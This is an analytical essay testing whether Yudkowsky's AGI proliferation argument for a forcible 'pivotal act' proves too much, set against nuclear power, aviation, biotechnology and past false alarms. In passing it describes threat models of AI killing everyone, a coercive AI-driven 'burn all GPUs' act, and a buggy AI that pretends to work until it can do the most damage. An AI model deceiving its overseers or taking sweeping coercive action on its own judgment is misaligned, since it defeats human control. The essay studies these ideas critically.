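# Does the AGI proliferation argument prove too much about other technologies?

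## The proliferation argument and what it means to prove too much

According to the AGI proliferation argument, the ability to build world-destroying AI will spread until someone misuses such an AI or loses control of it, so whoever first has safe AI must forcibly stop everyone else. Critics reply that this proves too much, because the same reasoning would have justified forcibly stopping nuclear power, recombinant DNA, strong cryptography or the internet.

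Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Much of the debate about its dangers concerns alignment, the problem of making such a system reliably pursue the aims its builders intend. The proliferation argument starts from the assumption that one laboratory has solved this problem and built a powerful system that behaves well. Other laboratories with less skill or less care are still at work, and the first laboratory's success does not make their systems safe. A forcible stop would end their work through coercion, sabotage or attack, rather than through persuasion, a treaty, or a state's regulation of its own citizens.

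### Yudkowsky's version

The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe that he posted on LessWrong, the community blog he founded in 2009. Points 3 to 7 of the list contain the argument. Laid out with every step it needs, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Scale premise: one failure or misuse could destroy civilization, with no recovery and no second try.
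2. Spread premise: the number of capable actors (states, firms, groups or people able to cause the catastrophe, by intent or by accident) keeps growing, so sooner or later one of them causes it.
3. Defense premise: protective measures will not contain the harm once the capability exists.
4. Delay premise: voluntary restraint and agreements postpone the catastrophe but do not prevent it.
5. Power premise: some actor will be able to stop all the others, lastingly and at a cost below that of the danger.

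Conclusion: the first holder of safe AGI must forcibly stop the rest.

Yudkowsky states the scale, spread and delay premises outright. On scale, he grants that builders can learn a good deal from weak systems, but holds that the first system strong enough to kill everyone has to work the first time. On spread, he points out that GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems, are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to, with weaker actors following. If all the powerful actors held back together, he argues, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He adds that a laboratory that built only weak, harmless systems would not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later.

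The five points do not include the defense premise, and the conclusion does not follow without it. If well-behaved AI systems could detect and contain badly behaved ones, a rival's failure might be a serious accident that the world survives. Yudkowsky comes closest to supporting the premise earlier in the list, where he describes a superhuman system that designs self-replicating nanomachines and kills everyone at the same moment. That scenario leaves no time for defense, but the people in it also have no comparable system of their own.

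He states only part of the power premise. He says what the first holder of AGI has to accomplish, and that it must be done while only one or a few actors have AGI. He does not argue that anyone will manage it, that the stop would last, or that it would do less harm than the danger it is meant to prevent. The conclusion needs all three claims, since there is little point in telling an actor to stop everyone else if no actor can. Writers on the subject call a lead large enough to stop everyone else a decisive strategic advantage.

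Yudkowsky calls the required step a pivotal act, meaning a single large action that uses powerful AI to prevent anyone else from building AI that destroys the world. The reference site Arbital defines the phrase more widely, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes that definition and warns that people pick up the phrase from context and are tempted to stretch it. Some acts that fit the wide definition coerce nobody. Using AI to run copies of fifty safety researchers at ten thousand times human speed might qualify, because the copies could solve alignment before anyone else built a dangerous system. The delay premise is what introduces force, because if some actors will never agree to stop, whoever prevents them has to do it against their will.

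His example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". He offered it to show how much power such an act requires and said that he does not advocate it. Nanomachines hunting down every processor on Earth would have to work in an enormously complicated environment, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He called the example "a mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would take. He named no real one because, he said, every candidate he knew of lay outside the range of publicly acceptable ideas. An AI that writes good policy essays is safe because it is weak, but that weakness also leaves it unable to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A system able to disable the world's chips could also kill everyone if its builders had made a mistake. Anyone trying to end the danger therefore has to run a dangerous system without making such a mistake.

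Yudkowsky has also argued for a forcible stop by states, which would require no pivotal AI because they would act before anyone has AGI. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes his call for a moratorium backed by military action, including an airstrike on a rogue datacenter. This proposal relies on the exception he built into the delay premise, a halt that covers the whole world.

The argument also applies to AI that stays under human control. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger comes from the power superintelligence would confer and from lower barriers to building dangerous technologies. On that view, even a perfectly obedient system is dangerous, because it would obey whoever controls it.

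### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The five premises could also describe technologies other than AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a general form of the worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

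Bostrom illustrates a black ball with an alternative history of the atomic bomb, which he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not persuade his colleagues to drop the subject without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might try to confiscate all the glass, but pieces of it would remain scattered around for decades. In the actual world, nine states have nuclear weapons and,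 as far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever had one. Bostrom credits this partly to treaties, but also to the luck that bombs are hard to make.

His exact claim is conditional. If technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

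- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably intercept every individual or small group preparing something that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

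Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The scale premise sets a much higher bar because it requires harm from which the world cannot recover.

The spread premise has no fixed threshold, because the more a single use of a technology destroys, the fewer people need to be able to use it before it threatens civilization. Bostrom compares two cases in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In the first, they produce a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape, and the world might not count as vulnerable. In the second, they produce a germ that can kill billions from one point of release, and he expects civilization to last only a few years. Bombs that anyone could make in an afternoon would also threaten civilization, even though each destroys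 only one city, because hundreds of people among billions would use them.

Bostrom's hypothesis supports the proliferation argument less than their resemblance suggests. He leaves open whether it is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if at least one technology is a black ball, AGI may not be, so the claim about AGI needs its own evidence. He also allows that a period of vulnerability can end when protective technology becomes affordable, and the defense premise in effect denies that this will happen in time. The remedies he discusses are much stronger policing within states and much stronger governance between them, not one AI developer disarming all the others. The motives differ too. In "easy nukes" only people who want to destroy a city do so, whereas Yudkowsky expects well-meaning laboratories to destroy the world by mistake. If he is right,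 most of the actors capable of building AGI could be dangerous.

### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose that N actors can each cause the catastrophe, and that each has the same chance p of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. One actor gets through the year without causing it with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The yearly chance that at least one actor causes the catastrophe is therefore

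1 − (1 − p)^N

Over y years the exponent becomes N × y. If p is 0.1 percent, the risk from nine actors is about 0.9 percent a year, which looks tolerable, but about 51 percent over 80 years. With a thousand actors, the risk is about 63 percent in a single year. Nine is the current number of nuclear-armed states and 80 years is roughly the age of the bomb, but not all nine had it from the start, so the example overstates their exposure.

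In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) models how long a civilization lasts when N actors each have a yearly chance p of ending it. The median survival time is roughly 0.7/(N × p) years, so ten times as many actors means a tenth of the time. For nuclear weapons he sets N at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, because an actor needs both the design and the means to deliver the weapon on a civilization-ending scale. For biotechnology he counts the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers indexed under "genetic techniques" between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes a yearly chance of one in a million per person, which gives a median survival time of 3.8 years. If building a civilization-ending plague takes so much capital that only 2,755 organizations could do it, the median is 251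 years. Neither number is much use as a forecast, because one in a million is an assumption and writing five papers does not make someone able to build such a plague, but the calculation shows how strongly the survival time depends on who counts as capable.

Independence is a strong assumption, and dropping it can raise or lower the estimated risk. Laboratories that share designs and safety practices tend to fail together or stay safe together, so the thousandth laboratory adds little risk. In the extreme case where all fail or none does, the yearly chance of a failure stays at p however many laboratories there are. But each new competitor may also tempt the others to cut corners, which would raise everyone's p.

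Uncertainty about p also matters. If the evidence makes it equally likely that p is zero or 0.2 percent, the average is still 0.1 percent, but the risk from a thousand actors in one year drops from 63 percent to 43 percent and never passes 50 percent over any number of years. "Sooner or later" follows if the yearly chance stays above some fixed level, but need not follow if that chance falls toward zero. Differences between the actors make things worse, as Sotos notes, and a single capable actor set on destruction is enough to end civilization whatever the average.

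People can also change their behavior in response to the arithmetic. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to well-meaning actors who each judge separately whether an initiative is worthwhile. If the initiative is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error in their estimates, four actors are enough for about an even chance that one goes ahead. But actors who know how many others face the same choice can require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In their model, a lone actor could proceed on any estimate above zero, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error with two actors and to the full typical error with four. This caution reduces mistakes but does not stop actors who intend harm.

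Sotos's model makes two further simplifications that bear on the other premises. It ends with the first catastrophe and ignores near misses, so nobody in it learns from a narrow escape. It also treats defense as a change in N, so a good enough vaccine removes actors from the count even while the skill keeps spreading.

### Proving too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning also yields a conclusion that we reject. The standard example is *In Behalf of the Fool*, Gaunilo's eleventh-century reply to Anselm. Anselm had argued that anyone who understands the words "that than which nothing greater can be conceived" has such a being in mind. He held that existing in reality is greater than existing in the mind alone. If the being existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the description. The being, which is God, must therefore exist in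 reality. Gaunilo, a monk of Marmoutier, applied the same steps to a lost island more excellent than every other land. We understand the description, so the island is in our minds. It would be more excellent if it were real, so it must be real. Gaunilo wrote that he would think anyone who offered him this proof was joking, or else would not know which of them was the greater fool.

Anselm's argument and Gaunilo's island parody have the same logical form, so either both are valid or neither is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, Anselm's can succeed only if one of its premises is true and the matching premise about the island is false. The parody puts the burden on Anselm to find a difference, but does not identify the faulty step.

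A critic who says an argument proves too much can mean, according to Mizrahi in *On Proving Too Much*, that a premise is false, that the premises give only inconclusive support, or that the argument's form is invalid. The dispute over the proliferation argument is mostly about its premises and how well the evidence supports them. Mizrahi's outline of the false-premise reading infers that the original argument has a false premise because the parallel argument has one, but this does not follow from their shared form. "All whales are mammals, all mammals breathe air, so all whales breathe air" is a sound argument, even though the same argument about sharks has a false premise.

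The step does work when our reason for believing the original premise is an equally good reason to believe its counterpart. If someone expects AGI to spread because technology always spreads, they should also expect the dangers of nuclear power, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example, to have spread. But if their reason is that anyone can copy a finished AI model at almost no cost, nuclear power is not a counterexample, because reactors can't be copied that way. So we have to test the charge that the argument proves too much against the evidence for each premise separately.

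A defender of the argument has three possible answers. The first is to show a relevant difference. Anselm attempted this when he replied to the lost island objection that his reasoning fits only the being than which nothing greater can be conceived, since anything else can be conceived not to exist. The second is to accept the unwelcome conclusion that people should have stopped the earlier technology by force, which is hard to say of the internet but much easier to say of "easy nukes". The third is to amend a premise, which usually changes the conclusion too. For example, "AGI will spread unless governments control the supply of chips" is more defensible than "AGI will spread to ever more actors", but the new premise supports controlling chips before attacking anyone.

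Each answer requires judging earlier decisions, and the fair standard is what people knew, or could have found out, when they made them. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. The calculations made the test defensible, and the atmosphere's survival adds nothing to that defense because nobody had it as evidence beforehand. How far to trust such calculations is a separate question. Bostrom recounts that in 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because one isotope of lithium that they had assumed would contribute nothing added to the explosion.

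By the same standard, people whose fears did not come true may still have been right to act on them. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and colleagues, this set off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Whether he was right to speak in 1939 depends on how likely a German bomb seemed at the time.

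## The objection in its two forms: a parallel argument and a record of false alarms

Critics who say that the proliferation argument proves too much often conflate two objections. The first is a parallel argument, which replaces "AGI" with an earlier technology, keeps every premise as credible as it looked at the time, and shows that the premises would have justified an order that nobody should have given. The second is an inductive argument that people who felt certain the world had to stop some technology have usually been wrong, so the people who now feel certain about AGI are probably wrong too. The parallel argument needs only one case, but that case has to match AGI premise by premise, whereas the inductive argument needs many cases that can match much more loosely.

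### A parallel from 1932

Military aviation between the world wars is a good parallel, because well-informed politicians stated most of the premises aloud. Ben Landau-Taylor, in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), quotes a 1932 British parliamentary debate on disarmament. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, stated the scale premise when he predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization and that air power would do more than any other force to cause this. Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, stated the defense premise, that no defense against air warfare existed. He also thought that nobody could restrain air forces while each country kept its own civil aviation, which comes close to the spread premise. On delay, Baldwin said that complete disarmament would require abolishing flight, which he considered impossible: "We have never known mankind go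 back on a new invention."

Adding the power premise implies that the first country to gain a superior air force should have destroyed everyone else's aircraft and factories, airliners included. Neither man proposed this, and Attlee wanted to put civil aviation under international control.

The scale premise turned out to be false. World War II killed about seven percent of Europe's population, which Landau-Taylor says is comparable to the toll of the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century. New weapons such as tanks and aircraft probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths. Baldwin could not have known this in 1932, but he could have seen that the power premise was false, because no country could destroy all the others' aircraft industries without starting the war he feared.

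Other parallels test a single step in the case against AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI is dangerous partly because companies grow it through training, so nobody fully understands the result. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's review of their book, replies that people have always grown things they did not understand, including crops, institutions and markets. Markets even fit the book's definition of intelligence, since they predict and steer the world, and they have made people rich. The comparison shows that a system can be powerful and poorly understood without being a disaster. But a market is made up of people pursuing what people want, and the worry is that AI might pursue something else.

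### The inductive argument

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, Aaronson takes his example from the campaign against nuclear power. The activists of the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world from weapons proliferation, meltdowns and radioactive waste. Aaronson thinks their certainty could not have been more misplaced. He writes that they tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, which forced a greater reliance on fossil fuels and so created the conditions for today's climate catastrophe.

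He then qualifies this verdict by adding that if warming from fossil fuels turns out to be the only thing that holds off another ice age, the activists will have saved civilization after all. The ice age may be half a joke, but Aaronson uses the story to explain why he won't endorse anyone's detailed scenario for AI, whether it ends in utopia or extinction. Someone who reasons this way can't be confident that AGI will be safe either. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* makes a similar point about Bostrom's urn: if nuclear war or AGI ever kills billions of people, quantum mechanics will have been a black ball, though nobody would have predicted that at the time.

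Aaronson was also responding to a milder proposal than a forcible stop, which was to withdraw chatbots from public use. The worst harms he could name at the time were things like cheating on term papers and emotional distress. He worried that treating every rude chatbot as an emergency would teach the public to ignore warnings before a serious danger arrived. But he granted that for anyone who believes AI is likely to wipe out humanity, "nothing else is relevant".

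Activists may not have been the main cause of the decline in nuclear construction in the United States. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), attribute it mainly to economic conditions. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of their 191 planned or unfinished plants by a year or more. Fourteen months later, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, they had deferred 122 and canceled nine. Inflation had made borrowing expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected. If public opposition was only part of the cause, the activists did less damage than Aaronson supposes, though their judgment may have been just as bad. A reader commenting on Aaronson's post wrote that many of the activists must have expected fossil fuels to run out soon, in which case they could hardly have foreseen the result.

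Others have compiled longer lists. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the twentieth century, and that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s. Landau-Taylor adds cobalt bombs, nuclear winter, resource depletion and global warming, and says such fears follow a pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilization if taken to its extreme, usually with sound logic. Some of them then argue more loosely that it could happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, though no one has refuted the original argument.

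He accepts that each prediction needs judging on its merits. The pattern of false alarms is a good reason to check any inference from "possible" to "soon", but the proliferation argument relies on that inference less than most, because its premise is only that AGI will spread "sooner or later".

### Extraordinary intervention

A more recent version of the objection concerns the remedy. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary action by governments. They treat this as a matter of degree and give three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

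- It is precautionary, which means that it restricts an activity because of harms that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated. It is more extraordinary still if a less restrictive measure could deal with the same risk.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose useful product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal processes of government, for example through an emergency declaration, and so avoids democratic accountability.

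An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three features, but each one makes it harder to justify. A forcible stop by the first holder of safe AGI would be extremely precautionary and unilateral. Whether it would burden people who are not responsible depends on the version of the argument. Kapoor and Narayanan write about misuse, where the developer and the wrongdoer are different people. Yudkowsky expects developers to cause the catastrophe themselves by losing control of what they build, so stopping them would burden those responsible. But burning all GPUs would also burden everyone who bought one to play games.

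Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that demands for control escalate. They regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure, but think the strongest models stay out of general reach for a few months at most. A government that wanted to delay access for longer would have to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, and then public access to capable closed ones. It might go on to license each new release and limit where researchers can move. The next powerful digital technology would start the process again. Nuclear non-proliferation was expensive too, but states did not have to rebuild it every few years, and they could control enriched uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore ask supporters of extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop. They cite American attempts to restrict encryption software and bomb-making instructions as warnings, and would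 rather make society more resilient to attack.

The proves-too-much objection also applies to future technologies, because a rule that permits force against AGI may also permit it against whatever comes next. Like any slippery slope argument, it can be answered with a good stopping point. The scale premise provides one, since it would limit force to cases where a single failure could end civilization. That limit would exempt encryption and the internet, but perhaps not advanced biotechnology.

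### Whether AGI is a special case

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the line in the same place. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that they publicly champion nuclear energy, cryonics, human intelligence augmentation and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. They even approve of London's industrialization on coal, which gave many bystanders lung cancer. They argue that AI differs in "scope", because gambling with the whole species is different from gambling with your own life or the lives of customers or bystanders.

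This answers the suspicion that they would oppose any powerful technology, and they agree with Aaronson about his own example, since they support nuclear energy. But it does not show that AGI has the scope they attribute to it, because Baldwin also believed that the technology he warned about threatened civilization.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Aaronson in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023). He agrees that caution about nuclear power did more harm than good, and says the same of medical ethics boards and housing rules. But these cases are evidence about a reference class, the group of past cases that someone treats as similar to the new one, and he maintains that we may also look at the new case itself. In his example, Osama bin Laden is starting a supervirus lab and objects that exaggerated fears of progress have killed far more people than progress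 ever has. It is enough to reply that he is Osama bin Laden and this is a supervirus lab. On AI, Alexander points out that a buggy airplane fails in a predictable and limited way, whereas a buggy AI might pretend to work and wait until it could do the most damage.

The supervirus example is easy because nobody doubts what bin Laden wanted or what the virus would do, while people dispute both what a future AGI would want and what it could do. Alexander himself raises the worry that the opponents of every technology may have a story about why that technology is special, as anti-nuclear activists did about meltdowns and bombs. If everyone has such a story, having one proves nothing, and each has to be judged on its evidence. He leaves the worry unresolved and turns to a separate argument from the theory of betting, about never staking everything at once.

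The choice of reference class is just as open to dispute. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* discusses whether AI belongs with technological revolutions or with the appearance of a new, smarter species. Even the record of technological revolutions depends on how long one waits before judging. According to the post, farming worsened health and lifespans for around ten thousand years, and industrialization harmed most of the people it first affected, while vaccines and sanitation did good almost at once. The sample is poor, since it came from asking ChatGPT for the largest transformations and then, in an admittedly leading follow-up, for the case against each. Even with a better sample, such revolutions are so few and so different that a base rate drawn from them would be weak evidence.

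Gyges argues in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026) that a ban would be wrong because AI is a roughly normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are "but perhaps more so". But extinction also differs from a reactor accident in magnitude, so "perhaps more so" leaves open the main question of how much more dangerous AI is.

*AI risks are not fundamentally unique* also argues against treating AI as the single exception, on the grounds that if AI comes to drive most economic growth, pausing it would resemble pausing electricity in 1880. That would make stopping more expensive, which bears on the power premise, but it doesn't make AI safer. The post also compares humanity to the hunter-gatherers whose cultures farming wiped out. This was the end of the world for them, but the author is glad it happened and would accept a similar trade today. Hunter-gatherers who saw it coming would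 have had good reason to resist, so the comparison will persuade only readers who care about our successors as much as about ourselves.

### Which alarms get onto the list

A list of false alarms doesn't show how often alarms are false. Alexander discussed this in 2024 on Astral Codex Ten, after someone argued that fears about AI are baseless because people once feared coffee for no good reason. An advocate who looks for a false alarm and finds one shows only that at least one exists. To use the record as a guide, we would have to show that false alarms are more common than real dangers that people ignored, such as tobacco. Alexander suspects that nobody has done this.

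Lists of false alarms leave out correct warnings for different reasons. People worried too little about leaded gasoline, and it poisoned many children, so we remember it as a disaster. Governments heeded the warning about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and industry switched to substitutes. Such a success is easily mistaken for a false alarm. In an essay about apocalypses that never came, Landau-Taylor cites CFCs and acid rain as problems that industrial society has solved, though he mentions that most wealthy countries mandated the cleanup. The warnings about lead and CFCs were right, but they don't support stopping a technology by force, because regulation and treaties ended both uses without military action.

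Predictions of extinction also have a selection problem, since nobody would be left to list one that came true. Even without that problem, survival would be weaker evidence against them than it seems. Russell's odds gave humanity a one in four chance of surviving. Someone in 1963 might have thought the risk was equally likely to be Russell's 75 percent or only 5 percent. After surviving, that person should still give Russell's figure about a 21 percent chance of having been right.

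Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms and checked each against the scientific literature. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which requires that a government acted on a suspected risk and that later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. The four were saccharin, food irradiation, a corn blight that officials expected to return in 1971, and the swine flu of 1976. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled.

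The result depends heavily on the definition of a false alarm. The fear that the measles vaccine causes autism does not count as one, because no government restricted the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the study used questionable criteria and labeled highly uncertain risks "real". The 88 disputed cases also cannot show what share of all alarms are false. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the series in which the chapter appeared, has the opposite bias. Its first volume contained only cases in which people ignored early warnings, so anyone who relied on it alone would think that alarms are always right.

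The swine flu case shows that people can have good reason to raise an alarm that turns out to be false. In January 1976 a new flu strain resembling the deadly virus of 1918 appeared among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. Scientists had never seen a new strain appear without a major epidemic following. The government tried to vaccinate the whole country and reached 40 million people, but no epidemic came, and the program caused some deaths. The evidence at the time justified the alarm, but it is less clear that officials were right to start vaccinating. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic.

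Many supposed false alarms were partly true. algon33, in *The doomers were right* (2025), points out that machines did put textile workers out of work and that coffee houses did breed revolution. On this view, the critics foresaw real effects but were wrong to think the harms outweighed the benefits.

### What each objection can establish

A parallel with an earlier technology refutes the proliferation argument only if it meets two conditions. All five premises must have looked as well supported for that technology as they now do for AGI, and the order to stop it by force must still have been absurd by the standards of the time. Few cases can meet both conditions. If people could have seen that one premise was false, as with the power premise in 1932, the order does not follow and the parallel fails. If all five looked sound, force starts to seem reasonable, as it does in Bostrom's "easy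 nukes" thought experiment.

Even when a parallel between two arguments fails, it can show that they rely on the same weak kind of evidence. Baldwin and Attlee based the scale premise largely on the growing destructiveness of weapons, and this misled them. Anyone who supports the same premise for AGI by extrapolating from a trend has to explain why the trend is a better guide this time.

The inductive argument can only lower confidence, but the proliferation argument is sensitive to lower confidence because it needs all five of its premises to be true. If someone gives each premise an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent. If this person lowers each figure to 70 percent because of the record of past alarms, the chance falls to about 17 percent. The premises are probably not independent, which would make the drop smaller.

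A 17 percent chance that all the premises are true would justify expensive precautions when civilization is at stake. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the reasoning that the future will be fine because it is uncertain. But the same figures imply an 83 percent chance that at least one premise is false, in which case an attack on the other laboratories might be unnecessary, fail, or do more harm than the danger itself.

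## Bounded and unbounded harm

The most common reply to the proves-too-much objection is the scale premise, which holds that a failure of nuclear power or encryption would have left most of the world intact, while a failure of AGI might kill everyone. People can find out what went wrong and do better next time only if some of them survive the mistake.

Some large harms are reversible, and some irreversible harms don't end a civilization. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed for morning sickness around 1960, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, but governments withdrew the drug and made testing stricter. Hunters permanently wiped out the passenger pigeon, but their own lives went on much as before. Bostrom cites the inventions that let Europeans cross the oceans and project force as an example of technology that ended whole societies. He thinks these inventions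 could count as a black ball for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia, who had not invented them, but he knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions.

Thalidomide and the loss of the pigeon are examples of bounded harm, which is limited enough to leave people and institutions able to recover and learn. According to the scale premise, the harm from AGI has no such limit. Even bounded harm can justify drastic measures. Bostrom set his threshold for devastation well short of extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept far more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

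### Never betting everything

In his reply to Aaronson on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues for treating the two kinds of harm differently even when the odds are the same. A gambler starts with $1,000 and once a day may bet any part of it on a coin flip, at even money. The gambler is slightly psychic and calls the flip correctly 75 percent of the time. Each dollar staked comes back as $1.50 on average, so staking everything gives the highest average return. After five such bets the gambler has about $7,600 on average, but that average combines a 24 percent chance (0.75^5) of having $32,000 with a 76 percent chance of having nothing.

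The Kelly rule is to stake the share of one's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Because gains and losses multiply, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet changes the total. With a chance p of winning and a stake of f, that average is

p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

It is largest when f = 2p − 1, which is one half when p is 75 percent. The gambler's money then grows by about 14 percent per bet in the long run, and the median holding after five bets is about $2,500. If the gambler stakes everything, the second term contains the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Earlier wins cannot make up for a loss, because someone with no money cannot bet again.

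Alexander thinks science and technology are excellent bets and that society should take nearly all of them. He writes that going full speed ahead on nuclear power might have caused one or two more Chernobyls but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil fuel pollution. He then imagines ten gambles like nuclear power and ten like AI, each with an even chance of going well or badly. After the ten like nuclear power, a handful of people have probably died in accidents and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. The ten like AI lead to unimaginable abundance only if all ten go well, a 1 in 1,024 chance, and otherwise everyone dies.

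The even odds illustrate the contrast and are not an estimate. If each gamble had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all ten about 90 percent of the time. The comparison also treats AI as a single coin flip. A developer could instead release a slightly stronger system, see what happens, and continue only if the result is good, which is closer to betting a little at a time. Yudkowsky answers that this stops working at the first system strong enough to kill everyone. Whether AGI is an all-in bet therefore depends on whether some step toward it cannot be divided into smaller ones.

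Even if it is, the Kelly rule is too strict to settle the matter. Any chance above zero, multiplied by minus infinity, is still minus infinity, so a gambler who follows the formula never stakes everything, even with a 99.9999 percent chance of winning. A civilization that followed it could never do anything that had any chance of ending it. Alexander says that people should sometimes take such bets, and gives the example of a first vaccination with a hypothetical 0.000000001 percent chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone. He also finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries AI and dies of something else a century or two later. If doing nothing also carries some risk of extinction, both choices score minus infinity and the formula cannot rank them.

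Anyone who uses the argument has to dismiss some probabilities as too small to matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes its title from the principle that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be to deserve attention. It considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that anyone could then prohibit almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. It replies that this hardly matters for AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply separates AI from vaccination, but only by adding a premise about how likely the disaster is, so the argument no longer rests on the size of the harm alone.

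### Precaution against ruin

Environmental regulators faced the same difficulty long before the debate about AI. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) proposed a much stronger principle for a narrower class of cases, which they call ruin.

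Ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler's loss of a whole fortune. Anyone who keeps taking a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end, even if taking it once seems reasonable. Because ruin is permanent, Taleb and his co-authors treat its harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. People who want to go ahead must therefore show with near certainty that their plan is safe.

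This has the same flaw as the Kelly rule, and the paper's remedy is to ask whether the harm can spread. A pedestrian who steps into the road at the wrong moment dies without causing others to make the same mistake. Life has survived trillions of small natural variations over three billion years, so some kinds of risk count as practically zero. Vaccination is exempt because Taleb and colleagues see no systemic risk in it. These exemptions are sensible, but they don't follow from the mathematics, since a "practically zero" risk multiplied by an infinite harm is still infinite.

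Nuclear power passes the paper's test, at least in small quantities, because the damage from an accident is much smaller than global and researchers have studied it well enough for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Genetically modified (GM) crops fail the test because they can cross with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two, and because farmers grow a single variety over huge areas. By 2014 almost 90 percent of American corn was genetically modified, so a hidden fault could reach a large part of the food supply at once. The paper says that promoting GM crops to reduce hunger is like urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

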